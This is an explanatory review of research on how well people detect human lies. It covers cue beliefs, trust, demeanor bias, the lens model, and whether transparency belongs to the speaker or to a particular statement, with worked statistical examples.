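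#### Knowing the right cues

Another possibility is that good judges know what to look for. The belief, common around the world, that liars avoid eye contact and fidget is mostly false. What a person says is somewhat more informative. For example, truthful accounts tend to contain more detail and fewer contradictions.

Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people whether liars show each of 17 features of speech more often than truth-tellers, less often, or equally often. The participants then judged eight accounts of unpleasant personal experiences, half of them invented, which they either watched, heard or read.

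On average, the participants were right about only 5.5 of the 17 cues. As a group, they recognized only two of the ten features that distinguish lies from truths (coherence and inconsistency), and they got some backward. For example, most thought that liars correct themselves more than truth-tellers do, when the reverse is true.

People with more accurate beliefs about cues rated true accounts as slightly more credible (a correlation of .136) but did not rate lies differently. When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", the correlation between having accurate beliefs and judging correctly was .119 for truths, which was not statistically significant (p = .062), and −.029 for lies. The abstract nevertheless reports a small association with accuracy on truths. If the .119 correlation is real, knowledge of cues accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in accuracy on truths.

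Each person judged only four truths and four lies, so luck must have weakened these correlations too. Lack of knowledge seems to be the larger obstacle to a skill based on cues, since hardly anybody in the sample knew many of them. Bogaard and colleagues concede that the sample may have had too few well-informed participants to reveal a strong effect. The format made no difference to accuracy, which was just under 49% overall.

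#### Trust

*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) cites a large replication that found no relationship between people's general trust and their accuracy at detecting lies. Trusting people might be gullible, or they might be better judges because they have exposed themselves to more liars, but in that replication they believed more statements, whether true or false.

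In three studies with 679 participants, Bertram and colleagues expected to find the same greater readiness to believe. They measured trust with a questionnaire and asked for verdicts in a separate session. In one study, British participants judged whether 37 doubtful factual claims, such as that alcohol lowers core body temperature, were true or false. In another, the same claims appeared in speech bubbles, supposedly from other participants who might be lying. In the third, Americans acted as jurors and judged ten short witness statements about thefts and traffic offenses.

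Trust did not predict verdicts in any of the studies. Trusting people expected to meet fewer liars in daily life, but in the two studies that report the comparison, this expectation had no detectable effect on how many claims they accepted.

The participants differed in credulity. In the first study, the number of "true" verdicts out of 37 had a standard deviation of 4.6, compared with about 3.0 for coin tosses. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for real differences between people, close to the spread in judge credulity in Masip and colleagues' data. So some people do say "true" more readily than others, but asking them how trusting they are does not identify which ones. This may hold only for written claims with no real person behind them. The judges in these studies had no sender to watch, and the studies did not measure whether anyone could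 tell a lie from a truth.

### Skills that the usual test leaves out

Someone who does no better than others in these experiments could still be good at other parts of detecting lies, such as becoming suspicious at the right moment, asking a revealing question or knowing when people have a reason to lie.

#### Unprompted suspicion

Standard experiments cannot measure who becomes suspicious without prompting, because asking participants whether a statement is a lie prompts suspicion. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people passively believe what they hear until something triggers doubt. If so, people who detect lies well outside the laboratory may be those who become suspicious at the right times, an ability that would not affect their scores on the usual test.

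*Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) describes a 2015 study in which people worked on a group activity without knowing that one member was a traitor. Nobody reported any suspicion at the time, but when the researchers later revealed that there had been a traitor, 66% identified the right person. So people had noticed something useful and had not acted on it. How impressive 66% is depends on the number of suspects. The result also concerns people in general, and does not show that some individuals are consistently better than others at becoming suspicious unprompted.

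#### Evidence and context

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, reviews several experiments that tested the value of context much more directly and found large effects. In one by Blair and colleagues, judges caught more lies about a theft when they knew where it had happened and what was taken, but only if the experimenters encouraged them to use this information. In another, judges who knew the motive behind a statement were almost perfectly accurate.

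These experiments show that ordinary people can detect lies when they have good information, but when everyone scores close to 100%, nobody can stand out as especially skilled. Skill is more likely to matter in getting the information. A 2014 study by Levine and other colleagues found that expert interviewers who could question people about possible cheating classified almost all of them correctly. Students who watched recordings of those interviews did nearly as well, so the experts' advantage was evidently in their questions, which made the senders easy for anyone to read.

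Street's *adaptive lie detector* account (ALIED) proposes that judges rely on evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail, when that evidence is informative. When it isn't, they fall back on general knowledge about the situation, such as the belief that salespeople often lie. On this account, truth bias is a reasonable guess because most people tell the truth most of the time, and the same judge should lean toward "lie" where lying is common.

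On this account, a person who knows how common lying is in different situations could detect lies well. That knowledge doesn't help in the usual experiment, because half of the statements are lies and a judge can't improve accuracy by favoring "lie" or "truth" as an answer.

Street cites evidence that people become more skeptical when they expect lies or when the situation gives speakers a reason to lie. But he says the account is about how people form judgments, not directly about how they reach accurate ones. He also says that, as of 2015, nobody had tested its numerical predictions. He doesn't claim that some people adapt better than others. Police officers, who tend to suspect more statements than other people do, would be well adapted only if the people they question lie as often as the officers assume.

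#### Reactions that judges can't report

Ten Brinke and colleagues propose that nearly everybody detects lies, but unconsciously. Their *tipping point* framework argues that the mind registers deception as a threat, but because calling somebody a liar is socially risky, it keeps the information out of awareness until the danger of being deceived outweighs the risk of making an accusation. The framework predicts that indirect measures will be more sensitive to deception than verdicts and that threatened people will judge more accurately.

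Some evidence suggests that people are indirectly sensitive to lies. In one experiment, people watched senders lie or tell the truth, and later saw the senders' faces flashed too briefly to notice. They were then faster to sort words such as "deception" after a liar's face and words such as "honesty" after a truth-teller's. In another experiment, people's skin temperature fell when they observed lies. Ten Brinke and colleagues accept that the effects are modest, and cite two critical replies, one of which points out that a significant difference between two averages doesn't imply accurate classification.

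In signal detection theory, if the average reactions to truths and to lies are *d′* standard deviations apart, the best cutoff classifies a share Φ(*d′*/2) of the statements correctly, where Φ is the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is easy to establish with enough participants, but it allows only 54% accuracy, the same as people's ordinary verdicts. Reaching 70% requires a difference of about 1.05. A measure can therefore show a reliable average difference between truths and lies and still be of little use for judging individual statements.

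The claim that conscious thought interferes with lie detection rests partly on patients with damage to the brain's speech-comprehension areas, who were 60% accurate when healthy observers were 47% accurate. Law and colleagues' foreign-language experiment roughly tests this idea, since their students couldn't easily be distracted by words they didn't understand. The students averaged 45%, so not understanding the words wasn't enough to reveal a hidden ability to detect lies, though the students differed from the patients in many other ways.

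Evidence that threat improves accuracy is harder to interpret, because several of the results cover only lies. In one experiment, people reminded of both death and the importance of honesty caught 58% of lies, while people reminded only of the importance of honesty caught 49%. Greater suspicion alone could produce that difference, so the number of truths the same judges rejected matters just as much. Ten Brinke and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are likely to shift bias as well as accuracy.

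Most of the framework was untested when they published it. They listed 36 example hypotheses and could cite related studies for eight. One of the eight concerns individual differences and is supported by a finding that people who are very anxious about relationships detect lies more accurately. They had no studies to cite for two other groups who might be skilled judges, people who are unusually aware of their own bodily reactions and people who are less concerned with being agreeable.

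## How an honest-seeming manner makes judges right or wrong

Some people look honest whether or not they are telling the truth. Judges are right about such a person's truths and wrong about their lies, and the reverse happens with someone who always looks shifty. These impressions come from the sender's *demeanor*, which *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) describes as a package of related cues that people take in as a whole. If demeanor is unrelated to honesty, it can make nearly every judge right about one statement and wrong about the next while average accuracy stays at 50%.

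### Why demeanor cancels out on average

Suppose judges believe a sender with probability *c*, whether the sender is lying or not. They are right about a fraction *c* of the sender's truths and 1 − *c* of the lies. With equal numbers of each,

average accuracy = ½*c* + ½(1 − *c*) = ½

| How often judges believe the sender | Correct on truths | Correct on lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
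| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Judges actually average about 54%, so they must get a little information about who is lying. Suppose they believe a sender's truths at a rate of *c* + *g*/2 and the same sender's lies at a rate of *c* − *g*/2. Average accuracy is then ½ + *g*/2, which again doesn't depend on *c*. Bond and DePaulo found a gap of nearly 9 points, which gives about 54%. Levine attributes the gap to a few transparent liars, who usually give themselves away.

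Demeanor's effect on accuracy cancels out only if honest-looking senders lie as often as they tell the truth. An experimenter can guarantee this by having every sender do both equally often. When each sender makes only one statement, the balance depends on which senders happen to be told to lie. With the 11.58-point spread in credibility from the 2008 meta-analysis, average accuracy would vary by about 2.9 points from one set of 16 senders to another (11.58/√16), and by about 5.8 points between sets of four. This is why Levine expects studies with few senders to produce results in both directions that other researchers can't replicate.

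### The demeanor bias

Real senders who seem honest when they tell the truth also tend to seem honest when they lie, but this consistency is only partial. In Bond and DePaulo's 2008 meta-analysis, the correlation between how believable senders seemed in the two roles was .39 over 35 samples. Zuckerman and colleagues described this *demeanor bias* in 1979.

The size of the correlation depends on how much senders differ in credibility and in detectability. The algebra is the same as for judges' scores on truths and lies. The covariance between how often judges believe a sender's truths and how often they believe that sender's lies is the variance in credibility minus the variance in detectability. It is therefore positive when senders differ more in how honest they seem than in how easy they are to read.

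If credibility and detectability are unrelated, the spreads that Bond and DePaulo reported (11.58 and 5.49 points) imply a correlation of .63. The larger spreads obtained by subtracting variances (12.9 and 8.7 points) imply .37. The observed correlation of .39 is compatible with either value, because chance variation in the verdicts weakens any correlation.

Masip and colleagues found a different pattern when they had fifty people judge one another. Both spreads were about 8 points, which implies almost no correlation between being believed when honest and being believed when lying. The demeanor bias therefore seems to depend on the material, and may be weak when the questions are as harmless as those in that experiment.

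### Matched and mismatched senders

In *Sender Demeanor* (2011), Levine and seven colleagues created conditions under which demeanor does not cancel out. They selected senders who looked honest or dishonest and sorted them by whether their demeanor matched their truthfulness. *Matched* senders were honest-looking truth-tellers and dishonest-looking liars, while *mismatched* senders were honest-looking liars and dishonest-looking truth-tellers. Levine describes real mismatched senders as smooth liars and awkward, socially unskilled honest people.

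The five experiments had 30, 113, 182, 30 and 35 participants. Judges were far more accurate with matched senders than with mismatched ones, and in the experiment with the strongest effect, the type of sender explained 98% of the variance in accuracy. Shortform's *Know How to Tell When Someone Is Lying?*, a second-hand summary of Levine's work, reports that at least 80% of judges were right about some individual senders and at least 80% were wrong about others.

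#### What the 98% means

Variance explained is the share of the variation in judges' scores that disappears once the two conditions are considered separately. An invented example shows how selecting senders can make it very large. Suppose judges believe every honest-looking sender 80% of the time and every dishonest-looking sender 20% of the time, regardless of veracity. Judges who see 16 matched statements average 80%, judges who see 16 mismatched ones average 20%, and luck spreads the scores in each group by 10 points. Each group's average is 30 points from the overall mean of 50%, so the share of variance explained is

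30² / (30² + 10²) = 90%

With senders whom judges believe 90% or 10% of the time, the share rises to about 97%. The senders in these examples differ only in how honest they look, and the judges cannot tell lies from truths.

A result of 98% is strong evidence that demeanor can outweigh everything else that affects a verdict. It also suggests that judges within each condition had very similar scores, and that differences in skill therefore had little effect. The people who seemed honest when the researchers selected them must also have seemed honest to the judges, so more than one group of viewers shared that impression.

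The 2011 experiments used extreme senders and left out the many people who look neither particularly honest nor particularly dishonest, so the 98% is not the share of ordinary mistakes that demeanor causes. In an unselected group with a credibility spread of 11.58 points, demeanor would account for only about 5% of the variance in whether a single verdict is correct (11.58² out of roughly 2,480). The 5% is not strictly comparable with the 98%, which refers to averages over several statements. Still, an ordinary experiment mixes matched and mismatched senders, so most of the effect isolated in the 2011 experiments cancels out.

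Selecting senders also doesn't show what makes them convincing. An honest-looking sender may have a pleasant face, a steady voice or a better story. To isolate the effect of manner, an experimenter has to vary it separately from whether the sender is telling the truth. *Sincerity vs. honesty* describes an experiment of this kind, in which 801 people watched a company spokesperson answer questions about a crisis. The spokesperson's manner was either sincere or insincere, and the answers were either honest or dishonest. The abstract reports that manner and honesty interact in their effect on the audience.

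#### Demeanor in a live exchange

In *Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication*, Van Swol, Braun and Kolb (2015) studied pairs of people who dealt with each other directly, either face to face or by text chat. One player, the allocator, received money to share with a recipient who didn't know the total, so the allocator could lie about the amount.

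Recipients who thought the allocator had a dishonest manner were more suspicious and judged truths less accurately. Under the simple model, they should have made up for this by catching more lies, but the demeanor cues did not help them do so. Recipients also caught lies better over text chat than face to face, which would make sense if faces and voices mislead more than they inform. The evidence about demeanor is weaker than it would be in an experiment that assigned it, because the recipients themselves reported how dishonest the allocator seemed, and their suspicion may have influenced that impression.

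#### When judges do worse than guessing

Mismatched senders are one possible explanation for accuracy far below 50%. In two studies that Stel and colleagues published in 2020, distrustful participants judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in the first study and 2.09 in the second. Trusting participants correctly judged liars to be more deceitful, by 1.07 standard deviations. Stel and colleagues suggested that distrust makes people rely more on false beliefs about how liars behave.

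Levine objects that relying on false beliefs should lower accuracy only to chance. Looking away, for instance, is almost unrelated to lying, so a judge who relies on it is guessing. Judges could be so consistently wrong only if the cue pointed strongly in the wrong direction or the senders were unusual. Levine suspects that the senders were unusual, and also doubts that the finding is robust.

His objection to the false-beliefs explanation is convincing, but his alternative is incomplete. He argues that intuitive judgments depend heavily on demeanor, while deliberate ones depend more on what the sender says. Intuition should therefore do well with matched senders and badly with mismatched ones. Trusting participants presumably relied more on intuition, so if both groups watched the same senders, a mismatch should have hurt them more than the distrustful participants, yet they were more accurate.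 The experiment would have to be repeated with many more senders to tell whether the difference between the groups is real.

### What an honest manner consists of

Three additional studies in the 2011 paper examined how more and less believable senders behave. Levine and his colleagues ended up with eleven behaviors and impressions. Four make a sender seem honest:

- being confident and composed
- being pleasant and friendly
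- being engaged in the conversation
- giving plausible explanations

The other seven make a sender seem dishonest:

- avoiding eye contact
- answering slowly and hesitantly
- fidgeting with the hands or feet
- looking tense or nervous
- having an uncertain tone of voice
- expressing uncertainty in words
- behaving inconsistently over the course of the conversation

Giving plausible explanations is partly a matter of content, so the list describes more than body language. Levine stresses that the eleven behaviors work together, and that the impression they create has little to do with actual honesty. A friendly, composed person who avoids eye contact may still seem honest overall, so it is hard to predict verdicts from a single behavior. *Dimensions of Deception Detection* similarly suggests that the many cues people use may reduce to a few broad dimensions, as judgments of personality and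 faces seem to.

On another page of his website, *Research Highlights (older stuff)*, Levine says that the appearance of honesty generalizes across audiences and even cultures. He also says that he and his colleagues cross-validated the eleven indicators, meaning they checked that the indicators hold up in new data. The claim about audiences fits the reliable differences between German senders that Law and colleagues found even with Australian judges. The claim about cultures is harder to assess, because people in different countries could agree about a few extreme senders and still disagree about most others. Independent testing is also less convenient because the honest demeanor index is proprietary and other researchers need Levine's permission to use it.

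### What judges respond to

Hartwig and Bond (2011) drew on a much larger body of evidence in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* They pooled 128 documents, with 4,638 senders and 18,837 judges, to find out which features of a sender go with a verdict of "lie". For 57 of the features, they could compare these results with data on how liars actually behave. The table shows some of these features, arranged so that a positive number always means more deceptive.

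| Feature of the sender | Correlation with seeming deceptive | Correlation with actually lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems incompetent | .59 | .02 |
| Seems ambivalent (the message appears inconsistent) | .49 | .19 |
| Gives an implausible account | .47 | .11 |
| Has a less pleasant face | .44 | .05 |
| Sounds uncertain | .43 | .14 |
| Seems uninvolved | .42 | −.05 |
| Is uncooperative | .41 | .32 |
| Gives few details | .37 | .20 |
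| Seems nervous | .30 | .12 |
| Averts gaze | .28 | .05 |

Several of these resemble Levine's eleven indicators and are much more closely related to seeming deceptive than to lying. Across all 57 features, the correlation, ignoring its direction, averaged .25 with seeming deceptive and .09 with lying.

Seeming incompetent is the strongest predictor of suspicion. Judges are much more likely to suspect senders who give this impression, although it was almost unrelated to lying (.02) in the three samples that measured it. That figure is rough because the samples had only 90 senders in total. Incompetence is also an impression rather than a behavior that researchers can count, so an observer who already thinks somebody is lying might rate that person as less competent.

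Other studies in the collection avoid this problem by telling senders how to behave, and they show that typical signs of lying themselves make people look dishonest. Judges found senders more deceptive when the senders acted out nonverbal signs (a correlation of .38 over 12 samples) or verbal signs (.35 over 10 samples).

People are not good at reporting what influences them. Hartwig and Bond cite a survey of 58 countries in which the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was about their gaze. Yet the correlation between a lack of eye contact and seeming deceptive was only .15, weaker than for most other features. This gap between what people believe about liars and how they judge them helps explain why the participants tested by Bogaard and colleagues knew so little about real cues but were not much worse than other judges.

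### Weak cues or wrong beliefs

Judges might be inaccurate because they look for the wrong signs or because there is little to see. Hartwig and Bond compared these explanations with the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people infer something hidden from uncertain signs. In the simplified version they used, accuracy is the product of three numbers:

accuracy = *R*(lying) × *R*(judgment) × *G*

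All of them are correlations. *R*(lying) is how well a statistical formula can predict from the cues whether a sender is lying. *R*(judgment) is how well a second formula can predict from the cues whether judges will think so. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues. The estimates are

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

(The .21 is roughly what Bond and DePaulo's *d* of 0.40 becomes when expressed as a correlation.)

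The smallest factor is .36, so the main problem is that the cues predict lying poorly. If judges weighed the cues perfectly (*G* = 1), accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If they also applied them with perfect consistency, it would reach .36. But if the cues predicted lying perfectly, the same judges would reach .59. Hartwig and Bond cite a review of judgments on other subjects, where the average correlation between the cues and the truth was .80 and people's accuracy averaged .56.

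Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Of the 57 features, those more strongly linked to lying also tended to be more strongly linked to seeming deceptive (a correlation of .59). In 25 samples where researchers had measured both links on the same senders, the pooled correlation was .72. The correlations ranged from −.68 to .97, and judges tended to be more accurate in samples where they were higher.

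The .93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond could not calculate *G* in any single study. They worked backward from the other three numbers, which come from different sets of studies, and assumed that the errors of the two formulas are unrelated. The errors would be related if judges noticed something the researchers did not code, such as a slip in the story. Using typical values from other fields, Hartwig and Bond calculate that *G* would then be between .73 and .86. Even at .73, weighing the coded cues perfectly would raise accuracy only to about .27, so the conclusion about weak cues still holds.

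The claim that people "rarely rely on the wrong cues" is harder to reconcile with the table. Judges interpret nearly every cue in the right direction, but they rely heavily on competence and a pleasant face, which are almost unrelated to lying. The lens model shows that correcting such mistakes would improve accuracy little, because a judge who ignored every misleading cue would still have only weak ones left.

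The same correlations show how an honest manner can be so persuasive without being informative. Squaring them shows that the cues account for about 40% of the variation in how deceptive senders seem (.63²), but only about 13% of the variation in whether they are lying (.36²). Most of what makes a person look dishonest therefore comes from something other than lying.

Hartwig and Bond conclude that the best way to improve lie detection is to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently. Teaching judges the right cues has produced little or no improvement, and in one experiment by Levine and others, training in real cues and training in bogus ones both helped slightly. Careful questioning looks more promising. In a mock theft, liars and truth-tellers all touched a briefcase, and the liars then stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer announced at the start that their fingerprints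 were on the briefcase, both groups offered innocent explanations, and judges could not tell them apart. When the interviewer kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, liars often denied having been near it, so their manner mattered less because their answers could give them away.

### Where a believable manner comes from

Bond and DePaulo suggest that differences in credibility come from facial appearance and practice. This is conjecture, since their meta-analysis measured how much senders differ but not why.

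The evidence is better for faces. Hartwig and Bond found that baby-faced people seem less deceptive (a correlation of −.37 over 14 samples), and so do attractive people (−.25). Facial structure stays the same whether a sender is lying or telling the truth, so it would make a sender seem more or less honest in both cases, as the demeanor bias requires. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation of −.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in how deceptive senders seem, and studies that vary one feature tend to exaggerate its importance.

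One argument is that people learn through practice to control the impression they make. Truth-tellers and liars both want to be believed, so both can use the same skills. Hartwig and Bond also appeal to practice, but to explain why liars reveal so little. They argue that people lie often enough in everyday life to become good at it.

The effects of appearance and practice would be difficult to separate. A child with an honest face may get away with more lies, and so have more reason to keep practicing. A child nobody believes might give up lying or work harder at it. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out whether they start with an honest manner or learn it.

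## Whether transparency belongs to the speaker or to the statement

An honest or shifty manner leaves average accuracy at 50%, so something else must raise it to 54%. Levine attributes the increase to a small group of people who lie so badly that they usually give themselves away. The main challenge to this explanation, raised in 2023, is that a person who looks transparent in an experiment may only have told one transparent lie. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities in most experiments.

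### A few transparent liars

Levine says on his website that he had long wondered why people detect lies only slightly better than chance, and why the results are so stable. He set out his explanation in a 2010 essay, "A few transparent liars". He argues that most people outside the transparent group lie fairly well, so judges can only guess about them.

An illustration shows how few transparent people this takes. If judges are always right about 8% of senders and right half the time about the other 92%, then

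accuracy = (0.08 × 100%) + (0.92 × 50%) = 54%

The 8% was not measured, and it also assumes that judges read transparent liars perfectly even when they tell the truth, whereas a bad liar may give away only the lies. Suppose judges believe 61% of everyone's truths, 61% of ordinary liars' lies and none of the transparent liars' lies. About one liar in seven would then have to be transparent to bring belief in lies down to the 52% that Bond and DePaulo found.

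The model can account for the stability of the results. With 8% transparent senders, about a quarter of studies with 16 senders would include none, and average accuracy would vary by about 3.4 points from study to study. With luck in the verdicts included, half of the studies should have average accuracies between about 51% and 57%. Bond and DePaulo found a slightly wider range, with half between 50% and 58%, but real studies also differ in other ways.

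An average accuracy of 54% can't confirm the model, though, because every sender might be slightly transparent. The populations below have the same average accuracy and differ only in how much transparency varies between senders.

| How often judges are right | Average accuracy | Spread between senders |
|---|---|---|
| 54% of the time about everyone | 54% | 0 points |
| Always about 8% of senders, half the time about the rest | 54% | 13.6 points |
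| 75% of the time about 16% of senders, half the time about the rest | 54% | 9.2 points |

*Teaching Students About Sender and Receiver Variability in Lie Detection* (Masip, Levine and colleagues, 2019) provides the best data for checking this, from a class activity in which fifty people judged one another. Average accuracy was 55%, and accuracy differed between senders by about 7.6 points after removing the effect of luck. If there were only two kinds of sender, judges would have to read about 30% of senders correctly two thirds of the time to produce these figures. That would be a large minority of moderately readable people rather than a few very poor liars. A continuous range of senders, including some whom judges usually get wrong, would fit the figures just as well.

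### One transparent liar in a round-robin

Levine (2016) looked for transparent liars using a round-robin design, in which every participant is both sender and judge. The same set of verdicts gives each participant a score for ability, credulity, detectability and credibility.

Senders generally varied more than judges. Levine saw no sign of a general ability to detect deception, but one participant appeared to be an unusually transparent liar. The paper's subtitle is "evidence for a transparent liar", but the abstract more cautiously describes the data as suggestive of one.

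A sender who looks transparent next to the others may be at the top of an ordinary range rather than a different kind of liar, because somebody always has the highest score. If the detectability of fifty senders follows a bell curve around 55% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the most readable of them should score about 73%. As with the supposed wizards among judges, the way to find out is to test the same person again, with new lies and new judges.

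### A readable person or a readable lie

The calculation still gives 54% if the transparent 8% are statements instead of people. Someone who usually lies well may contradict themselves once or choose a story that nobody would believe. In the table below, each invented sender tells two truths and two lies, and the cells show how often judges are right.

| | Truth 1 | Truth 2 | Lie 1 | Lie 2 | Average |
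|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent sender | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Honest-looking sender | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Sender with one clumsy lie | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 60% |

An experimenter who records only each sender's second lie will conclude that the third sender is the most transparent. The honest-looking sender will seem almost impossible to read, even though judges correctly judge this person's truths 80% of the time.

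In general, if senders truly differ in detectability by σ(sender), and a single sender's statements differ among themselves by σ(statement), then the averages of senders who make *m* statements each will vary by

√( σ²(sender) + σ²(statement)/*m* )

even with endless judges. When *m* is 1, no analysis of the verdicts can separate the two parts. More judges will only measure their sum more precisely.

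Levine et al. list several ways to make a set of 20 recordings: one statement from each of 20 senders, two from each of 10, four from each of 5, or ten from each of 2. If statements by the same person vary by 10 points, senders will appear to vary by 10, 7, 5 and 3 points respectively, even if there is no real difference between them. Recording ten statements from each sender best separates variation between senders from variation between statements, but two senders are far too few to estimate how much people differ, so a study needs many senders and several statements from each.

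When each sender makes only one statement, differences between senders also reflect who lied and who told the truth. Judges are right about 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so if half of the senders only lie and the other half only tell the truth, truth bias alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 7 points. The median study in Bond and DePaulo's first meta-analysis had 16 senders and 16 judgments per judge, which suggests that one statement per sender was common. Their 5.49-point estimate of the spread in sender detectability and the very large sender differences that Law and colleagues found probably both include a good deal of variation between statements.

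### Eighty speakers with four statements each

Volz and colleagues separated the two sources by reanalyzing an earlier study that had several statements from every speaker. Young (2023), in *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?*, describes how the recordings were made. Eighty students and staff members at Miami University each gave four short accounts on video:

- praise for a person they liked (a truth)
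- criticism of a person they liked (a lie)
- criticism of a person they disliked (a truth)
- praise for a person they disliked (a lie)

Each participant watched 16 of these statements, four each from White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and each set of four included all four kinds of account. Almost 3,000 people took part and gave more than 45,000 verdicts, or about 140 per statement if they were spread evenly. They also rated their confidence in each verdict.

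The judges were right about 51% of the time. They believed 71% of the truths and 69% of the lies, so whether a speaker was lying had almost no effect on whether the judges believed them.

Volz and colleagues then used a single analysis to estimate how much of the variation in accuracy came from judges, speakers and statements. Statements accounted for 21% of it, of which 16.8 percentage points came solely from whether they were true or false. Judges accounted for less than 0.01%. The analysis did not support the claim that accuracy depends on the speaker.

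### Why veracity explains so much

Truth bias explains how veracity could be the largest influence on accuracy when judges could hardly tell truths from lies. If a judge calls everything true, veracity completely determines whether each verdict is correct, even though the judge cannot tell the two apart.

With equal numbers of truths and lies, veracity's share of the variance in correctness is

(percentage called true − 50)² / (accuracy × (100 − accuracy))

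with everything in percent. Here that is (70 − 50)² / (51 × 49), or 16%, very near the published 16.8%. The formula involves how often judges say "true", and the difference between their reactions to truths and to lies enters only through the overall accuracy in the denominator.

| | Truths called true | Lies called true | Veracity's share of variance in whether verdicts are correct | Veracity's share of variance in the verdicts themselves |
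|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge who believes everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | (verdicts don't vary) |
| Volz and colleagues | 71% | 69% | 16% | 0.05% |
| Masip and colleagues | about 68% | about 58% | 7% | 1% |
| Bond and DePaulo's first meta-analysis | 61% | 52% | 2% | 0.8% |

*Shares calculated from the rounded percentages. The belief rates for Masip and colleagues follow from 55% accuracy and 63% "true" verdicts.*

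The 16.8% therefore mostly measures how trusting these judges were. It would fall to zero in a group that said "true" exactly half the time, even if that group detected lies better. The remaining 4.2%, which comes from differences between statements other than whether they were true, is more informative here.

### How much of the sender spread statements can explain

We can use this 4.2% to estimate how much of the sender differences in the class activity came from single answers, but the estimate depends on the scale. If the percentages refer to the variance of single verdicts, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the total variance at 51% accuracy is about 2,500 squared percentage points. 4.2% of that is 105, so the detectability of statements of the same veracity has a standard deviation of about 10 points (√105).

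Each sender in the activity gave eight answers, which reduces the effect of differences between statements on the sender's average to 10.2/√8, or 3.6 points. Statements would then account for about 13 of the 58 squared points of variance between senders, or 23%. Without that share, the standard deviation between senders would fall from 7.6 points to about 6.7.

Analysts often use logistic models, which measure variance on an underlying log-odds scale. If Volz and colleagues used one, the 4.2% corresponds to about 9 points per statement and the share falls to about 17%. Readers can't tell from the published veracity share which scale the researchers used, because the belief rates imply a veracity share of 16% on one scale and about 17% on the other.

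Most of the 21% is veracity, which largely cancels out of the sender averages because each sender was supposed to lie in four answers and tell the truth in four. Using the whole 21% would give a statement spread of 23 points, or 23/√8 = 8.1 for an average of eight answers, and would make statement differences appear to explain the sender differences completely. The cancellation isn't perfect, because eleven senders got confused about when to lie. If each of them made one slip, it would have shifted their individual scores by about 3 points and added about 2 squared points to the variance between senders.

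Statements and slips together account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variance between senders. For them to explain all of it, answers of the same veracity would have to differ by more than 21 points, which is about 19% of the variance in accuracy. That is over four times what Volz and colleagues found. Differences that large are possible with other material, but nothing in the 2023 figures suggests them. The class activity remains evidence that some people are easier to read than others.

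### Why the two data sets disagree

Chance probably doesn't explain why the 2023 study differs from the other data. If its 80 speakers were all equally transparent, luck and differences between statements would still make their average scores vary by about 5.5 points. A rough calculation suggests that a study of this size would detect a real spread between speakers of 3 or 4 points. It could have missed a smaller spread, but probably not the 6.7 points that remain in the other data.

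Young reports that the speakers may have been too similar. They were young adults, many of them psychology students, and may have differed little in attractiveness or social skill. This limits how far the study's findings apply to people in general, but it doesn't explain the disagreement very well, because the other senders were students too.

How much the judges heard from each person is a more likely explanation. In the class activity, they heard eight answers from each person, so they could compare a doubtful answer with the way that person normally spoke. The 2023 judges saw 16 statements from a varied set of speakers and had little or no chance to make such comparisons. If some people change noticeably when they lie, the change may help only judges who have heard them several times.

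Some of the students were friends. The researchers removed verdicts on answers that a judge already knew, but a classmate can know roughly what vacations somebody likes without knowing the answer. A sender with many friends among the judges would score as transparent because of what those judges knew. Repeating the activity with strangers as judges would show how much this matters.

The most serious limit of the 2023 study is that judges' accuracy was close to chance. If one or two of the 80 speakers had been perfectly transparent and judges had guessed about the rest, accuracy would have been 51%. The recordings therefore contain very little of the above-chance accuracy that Levine wants to explain. Praising someone you dislike in a short video is an easy lie, because you have nothing to lose and few facts to get wrong. People who give themselves away under pressure might tell it without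 trouble.

This defense creates a problem for the transparent-liar model. If 8% of people were transparent whenever they lied, there should have been about six among 80 speakers, and the chance of finding two or fewer is only about 4%. The model can fit this result if transparency depends on the kind of lie, but then transparency is no longer simply a trait of the person. Levine's statement that bad liars "usually" give themselves away is compatible with this, though it doesn't specify which lies should expose them.

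Short clips may also lead the study to underestimate how much the speaker matters when judges have an hour. A slip of the tongue matters a lot in a brief statement and much less in a long interview, where there is more behavior to average. According to Young, Volz and colleagues defend the format as typical of the field. They are right that the same objection applies to most of the experiments behind the original claim about senders.

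### What remains of the demeanor account

The absence of a sender effect on accuracy contradicts the idea that senders differ consistently in how transparent they are, because transparency would help judges with a sender's truths, lies or both without misleading them about either. The result is still compatible with people having an honest or dishonest manner, since the effects of demeanor on accuracy cancel out when a sender lies half the time.

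Volz and colleagues found that the detectability of truths and the detectability of lies differed from speaker to speaker, which is the pattern demeanor should produce. They consider this consistent with the idea of a match between manner and veracity. Such a match depends on the occasion as well as the person, because an honest-looking speaker's manner fits when they tell the truth but not when they lie. In an analysis that gives each speaker one overall accuracy effect, this variation appears as a difference between statements, so part of the 4.2% may be due to demeanor.

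According to Young, some speakers were more likely to be believed whether or not they were honest, perhaps because they came across as more sincere, but this effect seems to have been very small. Differences between judges were the main source of variation in the verdicts, accounting for 12%. If that figure refers to single verdicts, judges differed by about 16 percentage points in how often they believed speakers.

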